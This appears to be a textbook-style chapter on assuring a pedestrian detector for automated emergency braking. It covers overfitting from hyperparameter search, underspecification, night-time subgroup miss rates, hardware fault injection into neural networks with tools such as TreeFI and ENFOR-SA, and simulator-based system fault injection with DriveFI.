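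Schröder and colleagues ran each method 100 times on 64 data sets. After 250 trials of Bayesian optimisation with holdout, the winning model's accuracy on new data averaged 3.3 percentage points below its validation accuracy for two-class problems, and 2.9 points below for problems with more classes. Later trials also tended to have larger gaps than earlier ones, which means the method was gradually fitting its proposals to the validation set. The researchers call this pattern adaptive overfitting. It was statistically significant in 41 of 48 classification data sets but only 3 of 16 regression data sets, where the model predicts a number.

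Larger validation sets reduced the gap more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. On one data set, the gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as for random search when both used 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as large when both used 5,000.

### Kaggle competitions and image networks

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found much less cause for concern. They studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a data set. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their score on the public part after every submission, so they can overfit to it. They get no feedback from the private part, which determines the final ranking.

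In the most popular competition scored by accuracy, people submitted over 35,000 sets of predictions, yet the public and private scores stayed close. Among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point in the four largest such competitions. The few competitions with large differences mostly had very small test sets, or different kinds of data in the public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

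Validation set size probably explains much of the disagreement with Schröder and colleagues, who used at most 500 validation examples in their main experiment. If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.97 percentage points with 500 examples and 0.22 with 10,000.

The evidence on overtuning comes mostly from tabular data. The best evidence on image networks comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, for which Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each search, they trained 30 models with random settings, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. For eight image networks on CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On three language tasks with less data, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. In all five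 benchmarks, the top-ranked network was the same with either selection method.

Selection bias in a perception network with plenty of validation images may therefore be only a fraction of a point. But Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 randomly chosen settings at a time, and they warn that methods which learn from earlier trials could produce larger gaps. Waymo's search was also much larger, covering more than 10,000 architectures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, whereas a pedestrian detector mainly separates pedestrians from everything else. Schröder and colleagues found more adaptive overfitting with two classes than with many, which agrees with the theory in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

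The number of images can also be misleading. One of the Kaggle outliers had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A validation set with thousands of video frames of the same few pedestrians has a similar weakness.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate score would not show how the detector behaves in conditions the test data do not cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Two such pedestrian detectors might rely on different features, one on the outline of the body and the other on the contrast between legs and road. They would score equally well on daylight test data, but the second may fail after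 dark.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over 20 times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

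The same thing happened with ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance differed more on images from a type they had not seen. Training on more data did not remove the problem. A larger image classifier, first trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on damaged photographs, but its accuracy still varied far more between copies on those than on ordinary ones.

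*Losing the name before the box* (2026) describes five training runs of one object detector with different seeds. The run with the highest accuracy on its own task had the lowest coverage of objects outside that task. Five runs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that the model a search would select can be the worst by another measure.

Unlike overtuning, underspecification can't be fixed by adding more validation images from the same source, so engineers have to test directly for the property they care about. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that compare a model's performance across groups within the data, test it under new conditions such as another camera, or change one detail of an image that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

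### Pedestrians at night

A model can have a low average error and still fail on a rare group, like the children in the earlier example, even when the validation data include that group. Suppose the data contain 2,000 pedestrians, 100 of them at night.

| Detector | Missed by day (of 1,900) | Missed at night (of 100) | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 (3%) | 30 (30%) | 4.35% |
| B | 76 (4%) | 12 (12%) | 4.40% |

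A search that minimised the overall miss rate would choose detector A because it misses one fewer pedestrian in total, even though it misses two and a half times as many at night as the other detector. If the car drove mainly at night, A would be a much worse choice.

Real detectors have gaps of this kind. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The difference was 22 points by day and 25 at night. The overall difference by skin tone was under half a point, but at night the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians about 3 points more often than light-skinned ones.

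*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports higher miss rates for two less obvious groups: pedestrians seen from the side and those with their legs together, which is how people often stand while waiting to cross. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks also give too little information about detection of the pedestrians in most danger, such as someone directly in front of the car, and proposes separate measures for them.

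Adding artificial night images to the training data may not help much. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), the best method of generating them lowered one detector's miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm rates, only from 19% to 18%.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to keep the test set unused until the search is over. In the example with 1,000 detectors, the winner's error on this test set would be about 5%, not 3.4%. The test cannot undo overtuning, because the model has already been chosen, and it detects underspecification only if the test set includes the conditions where the models differ.

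A locked test set also becomes less reliable once engineers use its results to improve the detector. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one as validation data. For a pedestrian detector, this means collecting and labelling new images each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a partial alternative, a program that gives engineers results from the test data but limits how much each result reveals about it.

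Nested cross-validation is an option when data are too scarce for a large test set. The program divides the data into, say, five parts. It sets one aside, runs a complete search on the other four, and tests the winner on the part set aside. It repeats this for each of the other parts. Because no winner is tested on images that influenced its selection, the average error is free of selection bias. However, with five-fold cross-validation inside each search, 1,000 settings require 25,000 training runs instead of the 1,000 that holdout needs. At two hours per run, that is 50,000 hours of computing. Another drawback is that the average error describes the search procedure, which may pick a different setting each time, rather than the one detector that goes into the car.

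Reshuffling takes much less computation. The program splits the data anew into training and validation sets for every setting, so no setting can benefit for long from one lucky validation set. Schneider and colleagues found that this slightly increased overtuning on average. But with holdout and ROC AUC, a metric that measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, it cut the odds of overtuning by nearly a quarter and led to better models. The winning models' validation scores became even more misleading, so engineers who reshuffle still need a separate test set.

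Stopping the search early saves computing time and leaves fewer chances for a lucky score. One rule stops the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the scores. Schneider and colleagues found that this rule reduced overtuning only a little, but they tested it only with five-fold cross-validation, where there was less overtuning to prevent. A search that stops too soon can also miss a better model.

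Reporting every trial takes almost no effort, because search software normally keeps a log. The full list would show 1,000 scores centred on 5%, spread out about as much as chance alone would produce, so a reviewer could see that the search had found nothing. A reviewer who saw only the winner's 3.4% might conclude that the search had worked very well. The log has to include abandoned searches and runs that engineers started by hand, since these are also chances to get a good score by luck.

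Retraining the winning setting with new seeds shows how much of its performance depends on chance. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and the engineers should run the stress tests on all ten models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a simulation study on medical imaging, found that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

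Keeping the best of the ten brings selection bias back. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks by how often a tool could prove that small changes to an image would not alter the answer. Results on one test set predicted those on a second well for some networks, but for others the correlation was only 31%, so a seed that looked robust on the first set might be ordinary on the second.

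### What an AutoML result supports

The winning model's validation score is evidence that the search found a promising candidate, but it is weak evidence of that model's error rate, especially if the report omits the number of trials and the size of the validation set.

A locked test can support a claim about the error rate if it is run after the search ends. If the chosen detector makes 100 mistakes on 2,000 independent test images, its true error rate on images of the same kind is probably between 4% and 6%. This holds whether an engineer or an AutoML program designed the detector, and however many candidates the search compared.

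The test result applies only to the network that the engineers tested. Before release, teams sometimes train a network again with the winning settings on all their data, which usually improves performance but produces a new network. Since two networks with the same settings can behave differently in the field, the new network needs its own test.

Claims about a group need enough examples of that group. Detector B missed 12 of 100 pedestrians at night. Even if these had been locked test data, its true miss rate at night could be from about 6% to 20%, so the test could not show that it meets a 7% limit. A detector that missed only four of the 100 might still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Demonstrating failure rates as low as those in the safety standards requires far more evidence than a test set of this size can provide.

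## Injecting hardware faults into a neural network

A test set shows how a pedestrian detector performs on a computer that works correctly. But a neutron from the atmosphere can flip a bit in memory, or a chip can leave the factory with a defect, and a well-tested network may then give a wrong answer. Such faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers inject them to see how the network responds.

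### The parts of an injection experiment

A fault-injection experiment needs a fault model, a workload, an observation and a measure. The fault model specifies the kind, place, time and duration of the faults that engineers may introduce. The workload is the program that runs while the fault is present, together with its inputs. The observation is what the engineers record, usually by comparing the faulty run with a "golden run", a fault-free run on the same input. The measure turns these records into a number.

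For the pedestrian detector, the fault model could be a flip of one random bit in one random weight, lasting until the network is reloaded. The workload could be 1,000 camera images, and the observation could be the list of boxes the detector draws. The measure could be the share of runs that miss a pedestrian detected in the golden run. Injection measures only the errors that hardware faults add to the model's own, so if the healthy detector already misses a child, a faulty run that misses the same child counts as harmless.

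Fault injection deliberately introduces errors into a neural network's computation while leaving the input unchanged. Robustness testing instead changes the input, for example by adding fog to an image, and runs the network on working hardware. An adversarial example is also a changed input, designed to fool the network.

Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an attack on memory chips that cut a network's accuracy by up to 99%, and distinguishes such attacks from random hardware faults. An attacker can choose the most damaging bits, while random faults can hit any bit, so a failure rate measured for one is a poor predictor of the other. This section covers only random faults.

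### One flipped bit in a weight

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.5 equals 1 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
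| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Suppose this weight multiplies an input of 0.8, and the neuron's other inputs add 0.3. Without a fault, the sum is 0.7. The neuron's activation function replaces only negative numbers with zero, so the neuron outputs 0.7.

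If the lowest fraction bit flips, the weight changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the sum by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Such a small change almost always disappears in later rounding or leaves the confidence score on the same side of its threshold. Engineers call a fault masked when it has no effect on the output.

If the top exponent bit flips, the neuron outputs about 1.4 × 10³⁸. Neurons in the next layer that give this value a positive weight produce enormous outputs, and those that give it a negative weight produce zero. The rest of the image then has almost no effect on the output. The detector may report pedestrians on an empty road, or none on a crowded one, while the program keeps running normally. A wrong result that no check detects is called silent data corruption.

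Depending on the input, the same flip can also have a visible effect or none. With an input of 2 or more, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes infinity. Later arithmetic, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, may turn it into "not a number". A program that checks for these values can stop and report an error. With an input of zero, the product is still zero, so the fault is masked.

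Faults outside the weights more often cause crashes. For example, a flipped bit in a memory address can make the program try to read memory it isn't permitted to access, and the operating system will terminate it. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, found that crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption in every network they ran on graphics chips in a neutron beam. A crash is easier to handle than silent corruption because the car can at least warn the driver.

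In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped sign and exponent bits in the weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to measure how much the bit's position matters. About 1.8% of the flips turned a correct classification into a wrong one, and flips of the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of these errors. Trained weights lie close to zero, so their top exponent bit is always 0 and the next three bits are almost always 1. Flipping one of those three makes a small number smaller, which rarely matters. Flips in the fraction bits never changed the classification, so the error rate over all 32 bits would be about 0.5%.

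### Transient and stuck-at faults

A transient fault is a brief disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged. How long its effect lasts depends on where it occurs. The network overwrites its intermediate values with every new image, but a weight with a flipped bit stays wrong until the program reloads the weights.

A stuck-at fault is a permanent defect that makes a bit always read as 0, or always as 1, whatever the program writes there. The top exponent bit of the weight 0.5 is already 0, so a stuck-at-0 fault in that bit changes nothing. A stuck-at-1 fault turns the weight into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and reloading the weight doesn't correct it.

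In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected both types of fault into object detectors, including YOLOv3, an older relative of SMIRK's network. In the worst cases, one transient flip added more than 100 false objects to an image or erased about 90% of the correct detections. A single bit stuck at 1 produced false objects that persisted through a video sequence and covered up to 83% of the image, and it erased up to 64% of the correct detections.

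How long a fault lasts matters for emergency braking. SMIRK is allowed to miss a pedestrian in one of five consecutive images, so a transient fault that spoils one image would often do no harm, but a stuck-at fault can spoil all five.

Qutub and colleagues also warn against measuring the damage by average precision. This score ranks detections by confidence, so even many false objects with low confidence barely lower it. It also pools objects from all images, so 100 false objects in one image count the same as one in each of 100 images. The researchers instead count the images in which a fault changes the number of false or missed objects.

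### Circuit, processor and software

Engineers can inject faults at several levels. At circuit level, they simulate the chip's logic and change the values on individual wires or in registers, the processor's small internal stores. At processor level, they run the network on a real chip and use a tool to change the results of single machine instructions. At software level, they use a tool to change the network's weights or the outputs of its layers.

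Circuit-level injection is the most detailed method and by far the slowest. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used over three million simulator-hours to study 63 small test programs on a model of an NVIDIA data-centre chip that included only two of the real chip's many processing blocks. Circuit-level injection also requires the chip's design, which manufacturers rarely share.

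Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) describe *TensorFI*, an early software-level tool for networks written in Google's TensorFlow. It makes a copy of the network in which any operation can corrupt its own output, and the user chooses the type of corruption and how often it happens. They tested it on 12 machine-learning programs, with 10,000 injections for each setting. Each set of 10,000 took three to four hours on average.

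A model that predicts steering angles was more sensitive to bit flips than the image classifiers. A classifier still gives the right answer if its scores shift but the correct class still scores highest, whereas any shift in a steering model's output changes the angle. A pedestrian detector is partly like each, because it compares a score with a threshold but also calculates the position of a bounding box.

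TensorFI picks its faults at random. BinFI, a 2019 tool from some of the same researchers, searches for the critical bits with a form of binary search. Most operations in a network preserve order, so if a small change to a value alters the answer, a larger change in the same direction usually will too. BinFI can therefore test a bit in the middle of the range and rule out many others without trying them. According to *ISimDL* (2023), which compares several injectors, this smaller search space made BinFI more precise than tools that sample from all possible faults.

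| Level | What changes | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Wires and registers in a simulated chip | Very slow | Impractical for whole networks |
| Processor | Results of machine instructions | Fast | Cannot reach hidden parts such as schedulers |
| Software | Weights and layer outputs | Fast | Ignores how the chip does the calculation |

### Combining the levels

Modelling a single fault requires circuit-level detail only for the small part of the computation it affects. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this to combine software speed with circuit-level accuracy. The tool is designed for systolic arrays, which are grids of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total and pass data to their neighbours. Many AI chips are built around these arrays.

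ENFOR-SA runs most of the network as ordinary software. At the calculation chosen for the fault, it sends one small block of numbers to a circuit-level simulation of the array. The simulation flips a bit in one register at one clock cycle, finishes the multiplication and returns the result. The software then completes the run.

Simulating a complete chip with an 8 × 8 array took an hour and 16 minutes for the first layer of ResNet-50, while ENFOR-SA took under six seconds. Across five array sizes, ENFOR-SA was on average 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip. In tests on ten networks, it took only 6% longer than software-level injection.

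Software-level injection changed the predicted class in 2.98% of runs on average, compared with 0.55% for ENFOR-SA. Tonetto and colleagues conclude that the software method overstates vulnerability by a factor of 5.3. Many register faults have no effect on the array's output, for example when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an input of zero.

ENFOR-SA can also inject faults into control signals, which have no counterpart in software. One such signal makes a unit take over the running total from the unit above. If it switches on at the wrong moment, the error spreads to every unit further down the column, so faults in the top rows do the most damage. An engineer who can protect only part of the array would start with those rows.

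These results cover only the array, and only networks that use 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent bits to flip. ENFOR-SA does not simulate the chip's memory, its data transfers or the processor that controls it.

### How many faults to inject

SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they contain 240 million bits, and each could flip during any image. Nobody can test every combination, so engineers draw a random sample. Leveugle and colleagues published the usual formula for its size in 2009:

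n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults and e is the margin of error. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The expected share of harmful faults is p. Engineers who don't know p use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

When N is very large, the formula approaches t² p (1 − p) / e². For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is

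1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

With N = 240 million, the full formula gives the same number after rounding up. With only 10,000 possible faults, it gives about 4,900. A confidence level of 99% raises the figure for a very large population to about 16,600.

A margin of one percentage point is of limited use if the true rate is around 0.5%. At that rate, 9,604 injections give a margin of about 0.14 points, which is narrower than the formula's worst case but still more than a quarter of the rate. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 76,000 injections.

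A single overall rate also doesn't show which layers and bit positions are most vulnerable. Engineers who want a separate estimate for each of the 32 bit positions in each of 20 layers need 640 samples of 9,604 injections, or about 6.1 million injections in total.

### Fewer injections with TreeFI

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections by taking the stored values into account. Flipping the same bit can hugely increase one value and barely change another, so a method that ignores the values injects many faults that are unlikely to matter.

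TreeFI first runs the fault-free network and counts how often each value occurs in each layer. For each bit position, a regression tree (a simple model that splits data into ranges) then divides the values into intervals within which flipping that bit changes the value by a similar amount. Before injecting any faults, TreeFI gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change.

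The number of injections in an interval is proportional to W √(r (1 − r)), where W is the share of values in the interval and r is its risk score. Suppose 90% of a layer's values lie in an interval with a risk score of 0.01, and the other 10% in one with a score of 0.5. The second interval then gets about 36% of the injections, because its outcomes are much harder to predict.

Finally, TreeFI weights each interval's measured failure rate by W. If no faults in the first interval change the answer and 40% of those in the second do, the estimate for this layer and bit is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%. Without the weights, the extra injections in the risky interval would make the estimate too high.

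Bires and colleagues checked the method on ResNet8, which is small enough for them to test every possible bit flip in its intermediate values for a set of images. They aimed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

| Method on ResNet8 | Injections | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier statistical method | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |
| Every possible flip | 9,437,184 | not reported |

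TreeFI's average errors were within the target and smaller than the earlier method's. The largest reduction was on an image-recognition network called DeiT-Small, where TreeFI needed 72 times fewer injections. On average, it needed 45 times fewer for intermediate values and 11 times fewer for weights, which vary less.

The comparison with every possible flip covers only one small network. In it, Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of the two numbers that control the risk score, and 28 of them missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit. The failing combinations concentrated the injections too heavily on a few intervals. All the milder ones passed, including the one they recommend.

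### Protecting the network

Because the worst flips produce enormous numbers, engineers can protect the network with little extra computation by limiting the range of values that pass between layers. They run the fault-free network on many images and record the largest and smallest value in each layer. In operation, an added check corrects any value outside those limits. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) explains that checking only the activation functions is not enough, because values can grow again in the calculations between them. Some other layers therefore need limits too.

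In ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues found upper limits between 1 and 45, depending on the layer. A limit of 45 would reduce the faulty output of 1.4 × 10³⁸ in the earlier example to 45, which is still far from the correct 0.7 but no longer large enough to overwhelm the values from the rest of the image. Another version of the method replaces any value outside the limits with zero, which is much closer to the correct value in this case.

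Engineers can also run part of the network twice and compare the results. Duplicating everything doubles the computation, so they use injection to find the layers where faults do the most harm and duplicate only those. If layers with 15% of the computation caused 80% of the harmful errors, duplicating them would add 15% to the computation and catch at most 80% of these errors. A second run on the same defective circuit may repeat the same mistake, so duplication works better against transient faults than stuck-at faults.

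*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of information to choose which of two chips runs each layer. In simulations, this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.8 percentage points and increased latency by 2.4%.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common type corrects one flipped bit in a stored word and detects two. It does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic or schedule the work. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues switched it on in one graphics chip, silent errors became less frequent, but the share that changed the detections of YOLOv1, an early object detector, rose from 8% to 61%, because the remaining errors tended to affect many values at once. Crashes also became up to 30% more frequent, since the chip stops the program when it finds an error it cannot correct.

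To measure how well a protection works, engineers inject faults and count how many of the harmful ones it detects:

detection rate = harmful faults detected / all harmful faults

Geissler and colleagues report a detection rate above 99% for range limits. False alarms were rare for faults in weights, but in two of the three networks they were more common for faults in intermediate values.

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of harmful faults, not the total number of injections. If 1.8% of 9,604 injected faults are harmful, the rate is estimated from only about 173 faults. Even if the protection catches all of them, the true detection rate could be as low as 98.3%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate above 99.9% at the same confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 harmful faults with no misses, which would take roughly 170,000 injections.

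### Whether real faults look like the injected ones

A sample-size formula guarantees precision only for the faults in the fault model. TreeFI's model is a single flipped bit in a 32-bit number, and Bires and colleagues say that they do not assess whether it is realistic. Real faults can affect several bits or values together. If they often do, a larger sample of single flips makes the estimate more precise without making it represent real faults any better.

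Particle beams provide one check on software fault injection because they hit the whole chip, including parts that no software tool can reach. However, *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that they give little insight into how an error spreads inside the chip. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed graphics chips to as many neutrons as the chips would meet in more than 380,000 years of normal use. They also injected faults into YOLOv3 at processor level, using images of pedestrians. A mixture of four fault types, including random values in 32 parallel calculations at once, came close to the beam results. Single-bit flips produced 8.66 times fewer critical errors (those that changed the detections) than the mixture.

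The team injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which makes the agreement less impressive. But the difference between single flips and the mixture does not depend on the beam, and it has a physical explanation. Graphics chips schedule calculations in groups of 32, so one fault in the scheduler can spoil the whole group.

Tonetto and colleagues found that software-level injection made networks look too vulnerable, while here single bit flips made one look too safe. The two studies used different chips and number formats. Injecting faults in software bypasses the hardware that would have masked some of them, and injecting one flip at a time leaves out faults that spread. Engineers therefore can't assume that a software-level result errs on the safe side.

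The circuit-level study by Tung and colleagues found a similar mismatch for permanent defects. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors. About half of all corrupted values had become zero, and only 1% were infinite or not a number. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits.

Because zero is normally an allowed value, range limits that detect over 99% of harmful single bit flips could miss many of these errors. The errors may also do less harm, because Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that injected zeros were much less dangerous to YOLOv3 than random values. However, some of the control faults in Tung and colleagues' simulation corrupted 20–75% of a processing block's output, and an object detector is unlikely to work correctly with that much corruption. Some of the zeros also appeared because the output memory started out empty in the test. In a car,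 it might still contain results from the previous image.

Field data suggest that permanent defects deserve more attention than they get. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has a manufacturing defect that causes silent corruption. Defective AI chips typically produced a wrong output about once in 1,100 hours of checking, far more often than radiation would cause one, and they kept making errors. Car makers may test their chips more strictly, so the figure may not apply to cars. But a campaign that injects only transient flips does not cover permanent defects.

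An error can persist across many inputs even without permanent damage to the hardware. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier on a chip in a proton beam. After 61 correct answers, the classifier labelled the next 39 images as birds, although none of the test images showed a bird. The program kept running at normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors stopped only when the team reloaded the accelerator, as it did after every 100 images.

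At SMIRK's ten images a second, 39 wrong outputs would last 3.9 seconds, almost all of the four seconds the system has to act before a collision. These errors came from a single event on a chip with no added protection, and they might have lasted longer without the scheduled reload. A fault model that flips one bit for one image would not have included this event, and a monitor that only checks whether the program is still running would not have detected it. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the outputs themselves and making sure that a restart also reloads the parts of the system where a corrupted value can survive.

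## Injecting faults into a complete system

If a flipped bit makes the pedestrian detector miss someone, the car may still stop in time. To find out whether it does, engineers run the complete driving software in a simulator, inject a fault and observe what the car does. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the kind of computer used in a car, while the simulator supplies sensor data and traffic.

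### Why most wrong outputs cause no accident

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo. In one campaign they flipped random bits in the graphics chip that ran DriveAV, 800 times in each of three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% of the flips changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none put the car in danger.

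One reason is that driving software recalculates its commands many times a second from new sensor data, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. Filters also smooth the data. A Kalman filter combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, so a single wrong distance moves the estimate only part of the way toward the wrong value. When the detector loses a pedestrian, tracking software can keep that pedestrian in its records for a few more images. The road ahead is also usually clear, and a car with plenty of room can recover from a brief mistake.

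A second method of detecting the same hazard also helps. DriveAV has a separate network that detects drivable space, so deleting an obstacle from its list did less harm than in Apollo, which had no such network.

These protections work less well when a fault lasts. In one test, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, and the software then braked to compensate. In another, they injected 30 such faults when the car had too little time left to stop, and it ended up in an unsafe state.

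SMIRK has less protection against missed pedestrians than either of these systems, because its radar cannot trigger the brakes alone.

### How long the detector can miss a pedestrian

Jha and colleagues measure the room for error at any moment with a quantity they call the safety potential:

safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance

The safe distance is how far the car can travel before it hits something, and the stopping distance is how far it travels while braking to a stop. The safety potential is the safe distance minus the stopping distance. If it is positive, the car can still stop in time. Dividing the safety potential by the car's speed gives the longest time the car can delay braking and still avoid a collision.

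The table applies this to a pedestrian in the path of a car with SMIRK, assuming that the brakes act at once and slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. SMIRK checks ten images a second. In the first two rows, the pedestrian is in view when the time to collision drops to SMIRK's four-second limit. In the other two, the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead.

| Situation | Safe distance | Stopping distance | Safety potential | Longest harmless miss |
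|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h, dry road | 77.8 m | 23.6 m | 54.1 m | 2.8 s (27 images) |
| 70 km/h, wet road | 77.8 m | 47.3 m | 30.5 m | 1.6 s (15 images) |
| 70 km/h, dry road, van | 30 m | 23.6 m | 6.4 m | 0.33 s (3 images) |
| 50 km/h, dry road, van | 30 m | 12.1 m | 17.9 m | 1.3 s (12 images) |

On an open, dry road, the detector can miss the pedestrian in 27 consecutive images and the car will still stop in time. In the third row of the table, missing four consecutive images is enough to cause a collision. If the miss lasts half a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h, and if it lasts a full second, at about 52 km/h. The proton-beam fault that produced 39 consecutive wrong answers would cause a collision in every row of the table.

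The overall miss rate is less informative than how long each miss lasts. If SMIRK's misses were independent, its miss rate of 3.2% would produce two or more misses in about 1% of five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues measured 2.3%, so the misses tend to cluster, probably because neighbouring images are similar.

Smoothing also reduces the margin. Requiring three consecutive detections before braking would prevent a single false detection from causing ghost braking, but it would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, more than half the time available in the third row.

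### Searching for dangerous moments

Random injection wastes most of its runs because faults are harmless most of the time, and an exhaustive search takes too long. Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault in Apollo, each corrupting one output of one software module, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. A driving scenario had 2,400 scenes, one per camera frame. Trying every type of fault in every scene would take 98,400 simulations of nine minutes each, or 615 days.

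The tool DriveFI predicts which faults are dangerous before simulating them. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the perceived surroundings and the car's motion to the planned commands, then to the throttle, brakes and steering, and finally to the car's motion at the next time step. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. Its developers fitted the weights to simulator recordings, some with random faults and some with none.

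For each scene and fault, DriveFI answers a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if the throttle had been at 0.6 instead of 0.2:

1. Run the scenario without faults and record every variable.
2. Set the faulty variable to its corrupted value and remove the arrows that lead into it. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the fault cannot affect.
3. Calculate the car's most likely speed, direction and position at the next time step.
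4. Use the equations of motion to calculate the new stopping distance and safety potential.

DriveFI selects the fault if the safety potential was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.

Removing the arrows prevents a misleading inference. In normal driving, the software opens the throttle mainly when the road is clear, so an ordinary statistical model might infer a clear road from a high throttle value. But a fault can open the throttle whether or not the road is clear.

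In one example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another car moves into its lane, reducing the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the safety potential becomes negative, and even full braking cannot prevent a crash. The same fault would probably have done no harm a moment earlier, when the safety potential was still 20 metres.

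### What DriveFI found

DriveFI took less than four hours to select 561 faults from three Apollo scenarios. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

The hazards occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In one scenario, the critical moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car started to brake. Another scenario, with no vehicle directly ahead or behind, had no critical scenes. The throttle was the most common target, with 24% of the selected faults. DriveFI never selected the output of the camera's object classifier, presumably because other sensors could correct it.

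Testing all three scenarios exhaustively would take 1,845 days, against 58 hours with DriveFI, so DriveFI is about 760 times faster. The paper's reported speed-up of 3,690-fold comes from dividing the 615 days needed for one scenario by four hours, which leaves out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults.

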